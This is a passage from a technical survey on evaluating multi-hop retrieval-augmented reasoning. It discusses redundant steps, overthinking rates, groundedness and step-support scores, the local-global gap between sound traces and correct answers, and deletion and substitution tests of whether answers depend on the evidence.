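| Model | Questions | Still correct with gold evidence covered (%) | Still correct with all known copies covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
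| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the gold evidence was covered but became wrong when every known copy of it was covered. The samples are small, but covering random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers.

According to Yuan and colleagues, if the answer stays the same after researchers remove one passage, that passage was unnecessary. To find out whether the answer depends on the fact it states, researchers must remove every copy of that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used.

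For steps, the simplest remedy is to remove one, keep it out, and retest the rest. Once P7 is gone, P3 has a utility of 1 and stays. Which step is labelled redundant then depends on the order of testing, so the number of redundant steps is more informative than which steps they are. Another remedy is to group the steps that supply the same fact and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this for passages by having a model state the fact, look for other passages that establish it, and cover them all. For three of the models, this had 78% of the effect of covering the copies that annotators had found.

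### Extra hops and overthinking

People can also judge redundancy by reading the traces. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, gave 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue to six models from early 2025 and annotated all 1,440 outputs. They kept 1,080 after removing questions whose supplied text did not contain the answer. They count a hop for each different document a model draws on, and compare the total with the gold chain:

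| Hops in the trace | Categories |
|---|---|
| Same number as the gold chain | All correct; some incorrect |
| Fewer | All correct; some incorrect |
| More | Trailing irrelevance (the extra hops follow the required ones); early irrelevance (they come before or among them) |
| Any number | The model misunderstood the question |

Trace A draws on P1, P4 and P3, so it has the same number of hops as the gold chain, but one hop is incorrect. Its fourth step doesn't count as another hop because it returns to a document already used. Yadav and colleagues record such repetition separately as "overthinking". That label covers inessential details from the gold documents and circular reasoning, such as checking the same entity or relation more than twice. The single repeat in trace A probably would not qualify.

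These are the shares of outputs with overthinking:

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9 | 18.7 | 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.2 | 29.3 | 48.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.9 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.5 | 41.3 | 61.7 |

Every model's overthinking rate was highest on MuSiQue, where rates ranged from 36.7% to 61.7%. Extra hops were also common on long chains. On four-hop questions, 45% of traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73% of those from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed early irrelevance.

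Wrong answers were more frequent after early irrelevance than after trailing irrelevance on all three datasets. Yadav and colleagues conclude that early detours disrupt the reasoning more. They may be right, but missing or incorrect hops could account for much of the difference. A trace counts as trailing only if the model has already completed the required hops, while a trace with early irrelevance may have missed some of them or got them wrong.

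They also call overthinking a "systematic driver of reasoning collapse" and write that it almost always led to wrong answers on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The claim about 2WikiMultiHopQA conflicts with their other results, which show models overthinking in 19.1% to 41.2% of outputs but reaching near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy could hardly be that high if almost all of those outputs were wrong. Even a strong association would not show that overthinking causes errors, because a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer.

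### How many extra steps are too many?

Ning and colleagues examined how the gain from retrieval varied with the number of steps a trace had above or below the gold chain. Rollout deviation, by contrast, gives one missing step and one extra step the same score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL3.5-8B gained most when they took one or two extra steps, perhaps because these let them recover from a poor plan. The gain fell sharply for every model with four or more extra steps, and it also fell sharply when models took at least three steps too few.

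This curve has the same problem with hard questions, since each point covers a different set of questions. *AutoSearch* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, in which the researchers told Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, how many searches to make. On the single-hop questions of Natural Questions, one search was nearly optimal. On Bamboogle, a multi-hop dataset, accuracy peaked at three searches and then declined. Extra searches can therefore lower accuracy themselves, at least when the model is required to make them.

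In long searches, most of the extra length seems to come from agents not finding what they need. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that runs with wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs with right ones, and that 48% to 64% of the wrong runs never found a document containing enough to derive the answer. Late searches are mostly fruitless, but some are necessary, since a limit of 20 searches would have lost at least 8% to 14% of each agent's correct answers.

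Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what each search adds while the question stays the same. They tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two search agents that use the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B, and made them give their best answer after each round of searching and reasoning. The F1 of this answer is the partial answer quality, and the change in quality from one round to the next is the partial utility. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, most rounds had a utility of about 0, and in most runs, only one round changed the quality substantially. When searching helped overall, quality usually rose early and then stayed level while the agent continued.

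A round with zero utility can still be necessary. If the model in trace B had to answer after each step, it might score 0 after finding the author, 0 after finding the employer and 1 after finding the city. The first two steps would have a utility of 0, although the third depends on them. The agents averaged only 2.3 to 3.5 rounds per question, so a two- or three-hop chain should produce roughly one decisive round per run even with no wasted steps.

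The rounds after quality has levelled off are better evidence of redundancy. Tian and colleagues trained small models to predict partial quality and utility from the trace, and used the predictions to stop Search-R1 early. The average number of rounds fell 11%, from 3.21 to 2.86, and the agent kept 97.6% of its answer quality. Limiting every question to the same number of rounds reduced quality sharply. The predictions were only moderately accurate (their correlation with true quality was at most 0.44), so a better predictor might save more rounds.

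### Wasted steps and useful checks

Deleting step 4 from trace A would not make the trace more faithful in any of the usual senses. The trace would still match the same gold hops, the claim about Ellin's employer would still lack a source, and the answer would depend on the same passages. Redundancy mainly takes extra time and money. A score that mixes redundancy with support is hard to interpret, and Essentiality has this problem because it mixes redundancy with missing links.

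Redundant searches can prevent a model from answering at all. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a passage that directly answered the question into the prompt of Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, and made further searching optional. In 19 of 51 runs, the model searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer. Training may encourage this behavior. *SAAS* (2026) observes that a reward based only on the final answer encourages a model to search but gives it no signal about whether a search is necessary.

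Some extra steps are checks, and a check that finds nothing wrong looks like a wasted step. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four 2025 models solving mathematics problems. About 85% to 95% of the time, rechecking an intermediate result simply confirmed it. Long and colleagues label these confirming checks unnecessary, but that can be judged only after the check is done. Their method looks up similar past checks and instructs the model to skip the new one only if those rarely found an error. This cut the text the models generated by up to 20.3% while accuracy held steady.

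*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that carry out tasks on the command line. On average, 92.65% of the errors their checks reported were real, but the agents missed many others and repaired only 49.36% of the errors they had correctly detected.

A check is worth more if it brings in new evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies shared information as the central difficulty, because the checker often relies on the same evidence as whoever did the work. Step 4 in trace A has this weakness because rereading P3 can confirm "Leeds" but can't reveal that the claim about Ellin's employer has no source. A second search for her employer could return P2 and supply that source. The answer would stay the same, so this search would also count as redundant under a removal test.

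*HiPRAG* (2025), a method for training search agents, uses a test with this flaw. It gives the model each search query as a question, without any documents, and counts the search as redundant if the model still gives the same answer. A model that can name Ellin's employer from memory would learn not to look it up, which saves a search but leaves the claim without a source. HiPRAG uses another model to verify claims that the agent makes without searching. This can catch false claims, but a true claim made from memory, like the one in trace A, would pass.

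## Support for each step and for the final answer

The claim about Ellin's employer in trace A is true, but nothing the model retrieved supports it. Measures of step support detect this by checking whether the claim in each step follows from the retrieved evidence and the earlier steps. *StepGap* (2026) presents a checker for such traces that compares each claim with the evidence gathered up to that step. If the model in trace A had found P2 in its fourth search, the claim in step 2 would still have lacked support when the model made it.

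### The share of supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, defined what is now the usual groundedness score, which they call faithfulness. A language model splits an answer into short statements and decides whether each one follows from the retrieved text:

groundedness = supported statements / all statements

The score needs no reference answer or gold chain, so it is easy to apply to a new system. But it doesn't measure correctness. In the running example, the answer "Mara Ellin studied alpine mosses" would score 1, because P4 supports it.

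*HyCE-RAG* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction to compare its retrieval system with three others. All four systems used gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, to write their answers.

| System | HotpotQA: accuracy / groundedness | MuSiQue: accuracy / groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| HyCE-RAG | 71.57 / 60.10 | 56.73 / 79.23 |
| LightRAG | 60.17 / 54.61 | 27.12 / 37.22 |
| Vector search | 48.31 / 54.84 | 19.26 / 37.08 |
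| GraphRAG | 42.20 / 51.13 | 14.94 / 44.57 |

On MuSiQue, GraphRAG was less accurate than the same model without documents (17.82), but its answers were better grounded than those of LightRAG and vector search. HyCE-RAG was less accurate but better grounded on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. The accuracy score combines matching facts with similarity of meaning, so subtracting accuracy and grounding scores from each other makes little sense, but the differences in ranking don't depend on such a subtraction.

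The score also covers only the answer, which may be a single word. To check "Leeds", the language model must first turn it into a statement. If it writes "Hartwell Instruments was founded in Leeds", P3 supports the statement and trace A scores 1. If it writes out the whole question as a statement, trace A's passages don't support that statement, because none of them connects the novelist to Hartwell.

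### Averages and broken hops

Computing the same fraction over steps instead of answers solves this problem but creates another. Three of the four claims in trace A have support, so its score is 0.75. Without the repeated step 4, the score would be 2/3, so repeating a supported claim raises the score. In a trace of ten steps, one broken hop would leave a score of 0.9, even if the answer depended entirely on that hop.

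Some studies therefore require every step to be supported. If ℓ is 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one, the score of a trace is the product ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ. Trace A gets 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, and trace B gets 1. However, the product is 0 whether a trace is missing a hop or only contains an unsupported aside. Trace B would also have scored 0 if the model had added that Ellin was widely admired.

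*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) applied the strict rule to 1,002 answers from three early language models. It labelled factual and logical steps separately and did not count irrelevant steps against a chain. Of the logical steps, 87.5% were correct, but Wikipedia passages fully supported only 43.8% of the factual ones. At least one factual step lacked full support in 77.3% of the answers, and only 200 answers were correct throughout.

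The models had answered from memory, though, and the researchers searched for evidence afterwards, reading up to three paragraphs per claim. One of the four datasets asks for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, that Wikipedia can hardly support. Of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined, 19 were false and 21 were true. An unsupported step may therefore be true even if a reader can't check it against the passages at hand.

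### Which steps need support?

Traces also contain sentences that no passage could support, such as "Next I will look up Ellin's employer." Chu and colleagues require support only for substantive steps. They count a step as substantive if deleting it would remove a factual claim, an inference, a calculation, the identification of an entity, or a judgement about what the evidence covers. Plans, headings and restatements of the question are exempt. About 95% of the steps in their study were substantive.

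An arithmetic step is supported by earlier steps rather than directly by a passage. For example, a step that compares 1926 with 1960 relies on two birth years established earlier. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model generates populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, followed by the conclusion that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference is valid. Labeling facts and logic separately places the error in the step that introduced the figure.

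Common knowledge is the hardest case. In 13 of the 21 true but unsupported steps, the passages were relevant, but a reader would have needed another fact, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. Chu and colleagues let annotators use general knowledge to understand a passage but not to supply a missing fact. This rule is strict, since a step saying that Leeds is in England could fail if no passage states it. But a looser rule would need some way to decide what counts as common knowledge, and many facts lie between the capital of France, which clearly counts, and the employer of an obscure novelist, which clearly doesn't. When Jacovi's annotators could not agree on a step, the most frequent complication was world knowledge for factual steps and calculations or units for logical ones.

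### Local soundness and global sufficiency

Trace B has support for every step and still ends with the wrong city. Chu and colleagues call this the local-global gap. They define it with three yes-or-no judgements:

- Local soundness (L) is 1 if the evidence and the preceding steps support every substantive step.
- Alignment (A) is 1 if the trace pursues what the question asks for, with the right entity, relation and type of answer.
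- Closure (C) is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.

A response is globally sufficient if both A and C are 1. It falls into the gap if L is 1 but A or C is 0. Closure depends only on what the trace states, so a fact that appears in the evidence but not in the trace can't fill a hole. (Determinateness in LogicScore tests much the same link.)

| | Trace A | Trace B |
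|---|---|---|
| Average step support | 0.75 | 1 |
| Local soundness | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 1 | 1 |
| Closure | 1 | 0 |
| Globally sufficient | Yes | No |
| Correct answer | Yes | No |

The gap has three types. In path deviation, the model pursues the wrong target. For example, it might retrieve P1, P2 and P5, establish that Hartwell moved its head office to Bristol, and submit "Bristol" when the question asked for the founding city. In incomplete reasoning, the model pursues the right target but stops before it establishes the reference answer, for example after finding that Ellin worked for Hartwell. In answer decoupling, the model establishes the reference answer in its trace but submits something else, as in trace B and the response about *Please Give* and *Moonstruck*.

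### The study of 2,598 responses

Chu and colleagues gave the 866 questions that passed their screening to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, three models from 2025. Each question came with all its paragraphs, including the distractors, and the models wrote numbered steps followed by an answer. Two annotators labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and judged closure before seeing the reference answer. Another person settled disagreements.

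The answers were correct in 81.4% of responses. The traces were locally sound in 79.3% and globally sufficient in 88.0%. The paper calls a trace reliable if it is both, and 73.7% of traces were.

Averages and the strict rule give very different results here. The annotators found 936 unsound steps among roughly 12,100 substantive ones, so about 92% of the steps were sound, but 539 responses, more than a fifth of the total, contained at least one unsound step. Unsupported facts made up 41.8% of the unsound steps and invalid inferences 20.9%. Another 26.6% were misjudgments of what the evidence covered, such as claims that the passages did not contain the answer when they did. The remaining 10.7% were errors in calculation or in applying a condition from the question.

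The next table combines these judgements with answer accuracy. Several cells were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals, on the assumption that no reliable trace ended in a wrong answer. This follows from the definitions, because the screened evidence allows only one answer.

| Trace | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and sufficient | 1,914 | 0 | 1,914 |
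| Sound but insufficient (the gap) | 13 | 132 | 145 |
| Unsound but sufficient | 172 | 199 | 371 |
| Unsound and insufficient | 15 | 153 | 168 |
| Total | 2,114 | 484 | 2,598 |

By this count, 200 of the 2,114 correct answers, or 9.5%, were accidental. In 172 of them, the trace led to the right answer through at least one unsound step, as in trace A. The other 28 had traces that addressed the wrong target or did not establish the submitted answer.

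A wrong answer can have a sufficient trace, as 199 did, because sufficiency is judged as if the claims in the trace were true. A model that gets a birth year wrong and then reasons correctly from it has a sufficient trace. So does one that wrongly states that the passages lack the answer and then declines to give one.

The 145 responses in the gap consist of 69 cases of answer decoupling, 51 of path deviation and 25 of incomplete reasoning. They make up 5.6% of all responses but 27.3% of the wrong answers, so even a perfect check of the individual steps would miss more than a quarter of the errors.

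Results differ widely between datasets, which the pooled figures don't show. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of people, Ministral-3-8B answered 84.2% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly and had reliable traces for 80.9%. On MuSiQue, it answered 49.4% correctly and had reliable traces for only 24.7%, so about half of its correct answers there were accidental. The automatic judge was stricter than people on MuSiQue by about 4 points on average, far too little to explain the difference.

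### When the evidence is always there

Chu and colleagues supplied sufficient evidence with every question in this study to isolate reasoning failures. The rates therefore don't measure how often a search agent reasons soundly from incomplete results. Jeon and colleagues, who study search agents, separately check whether the evidence covers the question.

Supplying every passage also makes local soundness more lenient, because annotators accepted a claim if any supplied passage supported it, whether or not the model cited that passage. If the model in trace A had received all five passages, P2 would have supported the claim about Ellin's employer, and the trace would have counted as sound even though the claim came from memory. Some of the 1,914 reliable traces may also contain claims that came from memory but were supported by a supplied passage.

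### Why evidence checkers miss the gap

Chu and colleagues tested three automatic verifiers that compare claims with evidence: versions of RAGAS and VeriScore built on a 2026 model, and the older AlignScore. They set each verifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the reliable traces. They also tested two checkers without access to the evidence. The alignment checker used the question and the trace, and the closure checker assessed whether the trace entailed the submitted answer. The table gives the percentage of each group that the checkers caught.

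| Checker | All gap cases | Path deviation | Answer decoupling | Unsound traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment | 42.1 | 66.7 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure | 42.8 | 13.7 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

RAGAS and VeriScore did receive the submitted answer as input, so they could have detected a contradiction with the evidence. Averaging probably explains much of their failure. In the response about *Please Give*, five steps have support and the submitted answer doesn't, so a verifier that counts each as one statement would score the response 5/6, or 0.83. That is also the average RAGAS score of the gap cases. Reliable traces averaged 0.92 instead of 1 because the verifier rejected some statements that people accepted. A threshold low enough to accept those traces will also accept a response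 whose only wrong statement is the last one.

The same problem may explain why RAGAS missed most of the unsound traces, which it should catch. The study did not test a version that used the lowest statement score instead of the average. The two checkers that ignored the evidence did much better on the failures they were built for, but each missed more than half of the gap cases.

### Training models to close the gap

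Chu and colleagues also trained the three models with E-Closure, a method that uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In their example, a passage says that a book's author was born in Paris, France, and the question asks for the country. Changing the passage to Berlin, Germany should change the step about the birthplace, and the changed trace should lead to "Germany". Changing the question to ask for the city should produce a different trace from the same passages.

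The model learns to write the correct response to each version of the input. An additional penalty applies separately to the affected step, the whole trace and the answer. For each version, it pushes the average log-probability per token of the matching output at least 0.5 above that of the other version's output. Because the penalty applies to both versions, the model can't satisfy it by always giving "France" the higher probability.

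The figures below are percentages averaged over three models and three datasets, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Some are calculated from the paper's results for the separate settings.

| | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | E-Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 79.8 | 87.8 | 92.8 |
| Locally sound | 75.5 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| Globally sufficient | 86.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Reliable (both) | 70.0 | 81.9 | 89.0 |
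| In the gap | 5.4 | 10.7 | 6.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses improved the answers and the steps, but it nearly doubled the share of responses in the gap. Part of this increase occurred because training produced more locally sound traces, and only those can fall into the gap. But the gap also rose as a share of locally sound traces, from 7.2% for the untrained models to 11.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. With E-Closure, it was 6.5%.

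Most of the remaining gap is on MuSiQue, where it includes 12% to 19% of the E-Closure responses, compared with at most 3% on the other two datasets. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also constructed and checked the training data, so the trained models may have learned to write traces in a form that it scores higher. That would affect comparisons with the untrained models more than comparisons between training methods.

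### Groundedness and the evidence an agent holds

When an agent has to search, its reasoning can lack support because it found nothing useful or because it ignored what it found. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, separate these causes in a benchmark of what they call epistemic competence. Each set of search results gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient for the query, which gives an evidence state of 0, 1 or 2. A reasoning step is grounded if the evidence supports all its factual premises. The score for a trace is the share of its reasoning steps that are grounded, which they break down by evidence state:

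groundedness = Σ (share of steps in state k) × (share of those steps that are grounded)

Suppose an agent grounds 8% of the steps it takes in state 0, 49% of those in state 1 and 64% of those in state 2. If it takes 60% of its steps in state 0 and 20% in each of the others, its score is 0.27. If it searches better and takes 60% in state 2 and 20% in each of the others, its score rises to 0.50, although it uses evidence no better within any state.

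Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 traces from seven question sets, four of them multi-hop. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, and four were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The untrained model and a version with worked examples in its prompt grounded about 49% of their steps in state 1 and 64% in state 2. The corresponding figures were 50% and 55% for ASearcher, the trained agent with the best answers, and only 10% and 14% for Search-R1. But Search-R1 had a higher answer F1 than the untrained model, 39.3 compared with 33.5. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves answers without developing grounded reasoning.

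The labelling rules weaken this conclusion. The judge is told to mark a step as not grounded if it contains only a plan, whereas Chu and colleagues exempt such steps. All the agents scored below 0.2 on planning steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that they struggle to break down questions, but a sensible plan with no factual claims would score 0. An agent that writes more plans will therefore look less grounded. When Search-R1 summarized what it had found, 63% of its steps were grounded. It was also the best of the trained agents at writing answers from evidence that other agents had collected, with an average gain of 1.27 F1 points.

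One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. An agent had to name the first winner of *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner of the first series in 2001, wrote that it still needed to clarify which series was meant, searched again, and answered "Jack Dee". The paper treats the answer as correct and the reasoning as completely ungrounded. But the 2001 series was not on Channel 5, which first broadcast the show in 2011, so the agent had good reason to check which series the question meant, and the unsupported part is its final answer.

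The benchmark also tests whether agents wait for evidence before they answer. The untrained model gave a final answer without reaching state 2 in 63.1% of its traces, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. Search-R1 did so least often, in 22.6%, but in 18.7% of its traces it had good evidence and never answered. These figures probably understate how often agents answer multi-hop questions without full support, because the judge compares each set of results with the search query rather than the whole question. In the running example, a search for the author that returned P1 would put the agent in state 2 with two hops left.

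## Whether the answer depends on the evidence

A model can write a fully supported trace for an answer that it already knew. People who read answer accuracy as a measure of multi-hop reasoning usually assume an argument like this:

1. The model's answer is correct.
2. The question needs every hop of the gold chain.
3. Therefore, the model used every hop.

The second premise is ambiguous. It can mean that the supplied text contains no complete route to the answer once the evidence for a hop is removed, which Tao and colleagues call conceptual necessity. It can also mean that a particular model can't give the right answer without that evidence, which they call behavioral necessity. Annotators can check conceptual necessity by reading the passages, but the conclusion requires at least behavioral necessity. Even when the text requires three hops, a model can skip one because it remembers a fact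 or because only one city appears in the text. Testing for behavioral necessity requires removing the evidence and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

### Disconnected reasoning

Soon after HotpotQA's release, Min and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can answer many of its questions with a single hop, as Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) recount in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*. For example, if a question asks "until when", a model may only need to find the passage that mentions a range of years. Other researchers built models that read each paragraph separately and still found many of the answers. Trivedi and colleagues objected that such results prove only that a model can take such shortcuts, not how much existing models rely on them.

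Their own test, from 2020, estimates this for any model. It works as follows:

1. Split the gold passages for a question into two groups.
2. Run the model without the second group, then run it again without the first group. The distractors stay in both times.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence.
4. If that answer is right, the model can answer the question without connecting the two groups.

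They call this the DiRe condition, short for disconnected reasoning. In one of their examples, the question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A model can find the only passage about a country gaining independence and answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started.

Three gold passages allow three splits and four allow seven. A model meets the condition if it succeeds on any one of them, so longer chains give it more chances. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's normal score and its score on this test. They attribute that portion of the normal score to disconnected reasoning and the rest to connected reasoning.

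XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 points of this came from connected reasoning, about the same as for the much simpler 2018 baseline. As a check, a version of XLNet was trained to read one paragraph at a time, so it couldn't connect information across paragraphs. Its score on the test for disconnected reasoning was nearly identical to its normal score, as it should be for a model that can't make those connections.

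A model can select the gold evidence in the same disconnected way. The two outputs are then sets of paragraphs or sentences, which step 3 merges. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split inputs, the merged sets had an F1 of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. Disconnected reasoning can also raise the joint score. From the baseline to XLNet, the joint score for answers and paragraphs rose by 14 points, of which only 3 came from connected reasoning.

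Guo and colleagues later ran the test on four models that scored between 71.7 and 76.2 F1 on HotpotQA's answers. The models scored between 44.5 and 50.3 on the split inputs, about two thirds as much.

The DiRe condition can unfairly penalize a model for connecting a passage with something it remembers, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. The model in trace A uses the author's name from P1, recalls her employer, and looks up the founding city in P3. It can do all of this without P2, so it can meet the condition even though it reasoned from one fact to the next. This hardly mattered for 2020 models, but current models remember far more.

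### Deleting one hop at a time

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues published a simpler test. They ask a model each question with all the text, then ask it again without the evidence for one hop, and repeat this for every hop. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) covers only the N questions that the model answered correctly with all the text:

BNR = (1/N) × Σ (hops whose deletion loses the answer / hops tested)

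The sum runs over those N questions, so each question counts equally, however many hops it has. Trace B would not count because its answer is wrong. Suppose that deleting either P1 or P3 stops the model in trace A from answering correctly, but deleting P2 does not. The rate for this question is then 2/3. Trace A's evidence recall is also 2/3, but the two measures can differ. If a model retrieved all three passages but could name Ellin's employer without them, its recall would be 1 and its rate could still be 2/3.

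Deleting text might change an answer just by disturbing the prompt, so Tao and colleagues also delete a similar amount of background text as a control. The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in per cent.

| Dataset | BNR | Correct with all the text | Correct with background deleted | Correct with one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
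| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |

When a gold hop was deleted, right answers survived about 73% of the time on MuSiQue and 83% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. An answer that depends on every hop is lost whichever hop is deleted, so the share of such answers can't be higher than the share lost. This means at most 27.4% of the right answers on MuSiQue depended on every hop, and at most 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

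Even these low rates include some noise. On MuSiQue, models lost 2% to 4% of their right answers when background text was deleted, so a few points of the 27.4% were probably not caused by deleting the hop.

Tao and colleagues also tested two datasets whose makers had added false chains to mislead models that take shortcuts. The rates there were 43.5% and 48.9%, so models that had answered correctly still did so after more than half of the deletions.

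### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close off the shortcuts, and called the result REALHOP. They made three main changes:

- They replaced the entities in the question, the gold facts and the answer with invented ones, so that a model can't recall the answer.
- They split some gold facts into premises that a model must combine. For example, one sentence lists a manuscript as entry E7 in a catalogue, and another names the museum where entry E7 is on display.
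- For each hop, they added a competing path that starts with a similar but wrong relation and leads to a different answer.

In one of their examples, the correct path leads through a manuscript by a man's son to one museum, and a competing path leads through a manuscript by his nephew to another. The running example already uses invented names, but it has no competing path. One could add a passage in which Mara Ellin buys a barometer from Corbel Glass, and another about two sisters founding Corbel Glass in Hull. A model without P2 could then no longer answer "Leeds" just because it is the only founding city in the text.

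On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models' accuracy fell from 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%. Among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, its BNR rose by 66.6 to 69.7 points, so the increase isn't due to comparing different sets of right answers. Since no question has more than four hops, a right answer that survives the deletion of at least one hop scores at most 75%. An average of 94.4% therefore means that more than three quarters of the right answers depended on every hop.

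The three models were the same before and after, so a low BNR depends on the questions as well as the model. These models can follow a whole chain when the questions cannot be answered any other way.

A smaller experiment on 73 of the questions separates the changes:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy (%) | BNR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten gold evidence, no competing paths | 93.0 | 57.9 |
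| Strict competing paths added | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| All competing paths added | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the gold evidence and adding competing paths contributed about equally, at 34.6 and 33.4 points. The 34.6 points can't be credited to blocking memory alone, because the rewriting had two other effects. The invented facts appear only in the inserted sentences, so no other passage can supply them by chance, and some of them now come in two parts.

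### One piece of evidence or all of it

Studies that remove all the gold evidence at once find that answers depend on it much more strongly. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) reports that removing the gold evidence lowered the answer F1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 2024 model, from 0.780 to 0.244 on HotpotQA. Removing distractors of the same length changed it by less than 0.01. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), models that received no documents scored close to zero on MuSiQue, and most of them answered "Unanswerable".

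These results are consistent with a low BNR if models usually need some of the gold evidence but not all of it. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) found this pattern in two-hop questions, where removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one. The same pattern would appear if either passage were enough to answer the question, or if the model could make up for one missing passage from memory but not two.

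Answers can also depend very heavily on the evidence when the questions are hard. In the BrowseComp-Plus runs that Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied, some agents retrieved gold evidence and others did not on 366 questions. The agents that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. This comparison isn't a deletion test, and the agents that found the evidence may also have been better at using it. But the 2.2% accuracy shows that the agents could almost never answer these questions from memory.

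### What a deletion can't show

If an answer stays the same in a deletion test, the model can do without the deleted passage, but it may still have used the passage when it was there. Suppose a model reads the name of Ellin's employer from P2, and when researchers delete P2, it recalls the name instead. The answer stays the same, so the hop counts as unnecessary, even though the model used P2 the first time.

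Results from Abbas and colleagues suggest that this happens often. In their test, described earlier, they replaced a value in the passages with a false one instead of deleting it. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value for 220 claims without any passages. For 191 of these (87%), it still repeated the false value when given the edited passages. A deletion test would have counted many of these answers as independent of the evidence, although the model was following it. The questions were not multi-hop, so the percentage may not carry over to multi-hop questions, but there too a model that can answer without the passages may still use them when it has them.

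Replacing a value is therefore a better test of where a claim came from. In the running example, one could change the employer in P2 from Hartwell Instruments to Corbel Glass and add a passage saying that Corbel was founded in Hull. A model that then answered "Hull" would have used P2, while one that still answered "Leeds" would have relied on memory or a shortcut.

One problem with this test is that a model may detect the conflict between the false value and its memory. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the value in the passages and the one it remembered, and added that the source seemed wrong. Another problem is that small editing oversights can distort the results. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage about the 2016 Olympics could keep "2016" in its title. A model that took the year from the title then appeared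 to have answered from memory. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

A model told to answer only from the passages may decline to answer when one is missing, even if it knows the fact. BNR would count that as dependence on the passage, even though the model could have answered without it. Comparing rates between studies therefore requires checking whether the models were allowed to decline.

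Jain and Vedam try to detect use that the answer doesn't show. They asked models to list the passages they had used and to rate their confidence. They then combined three changes into one score:

divergence = 0.5 × change in the passages listed + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed) + 0.2 × change in confidence

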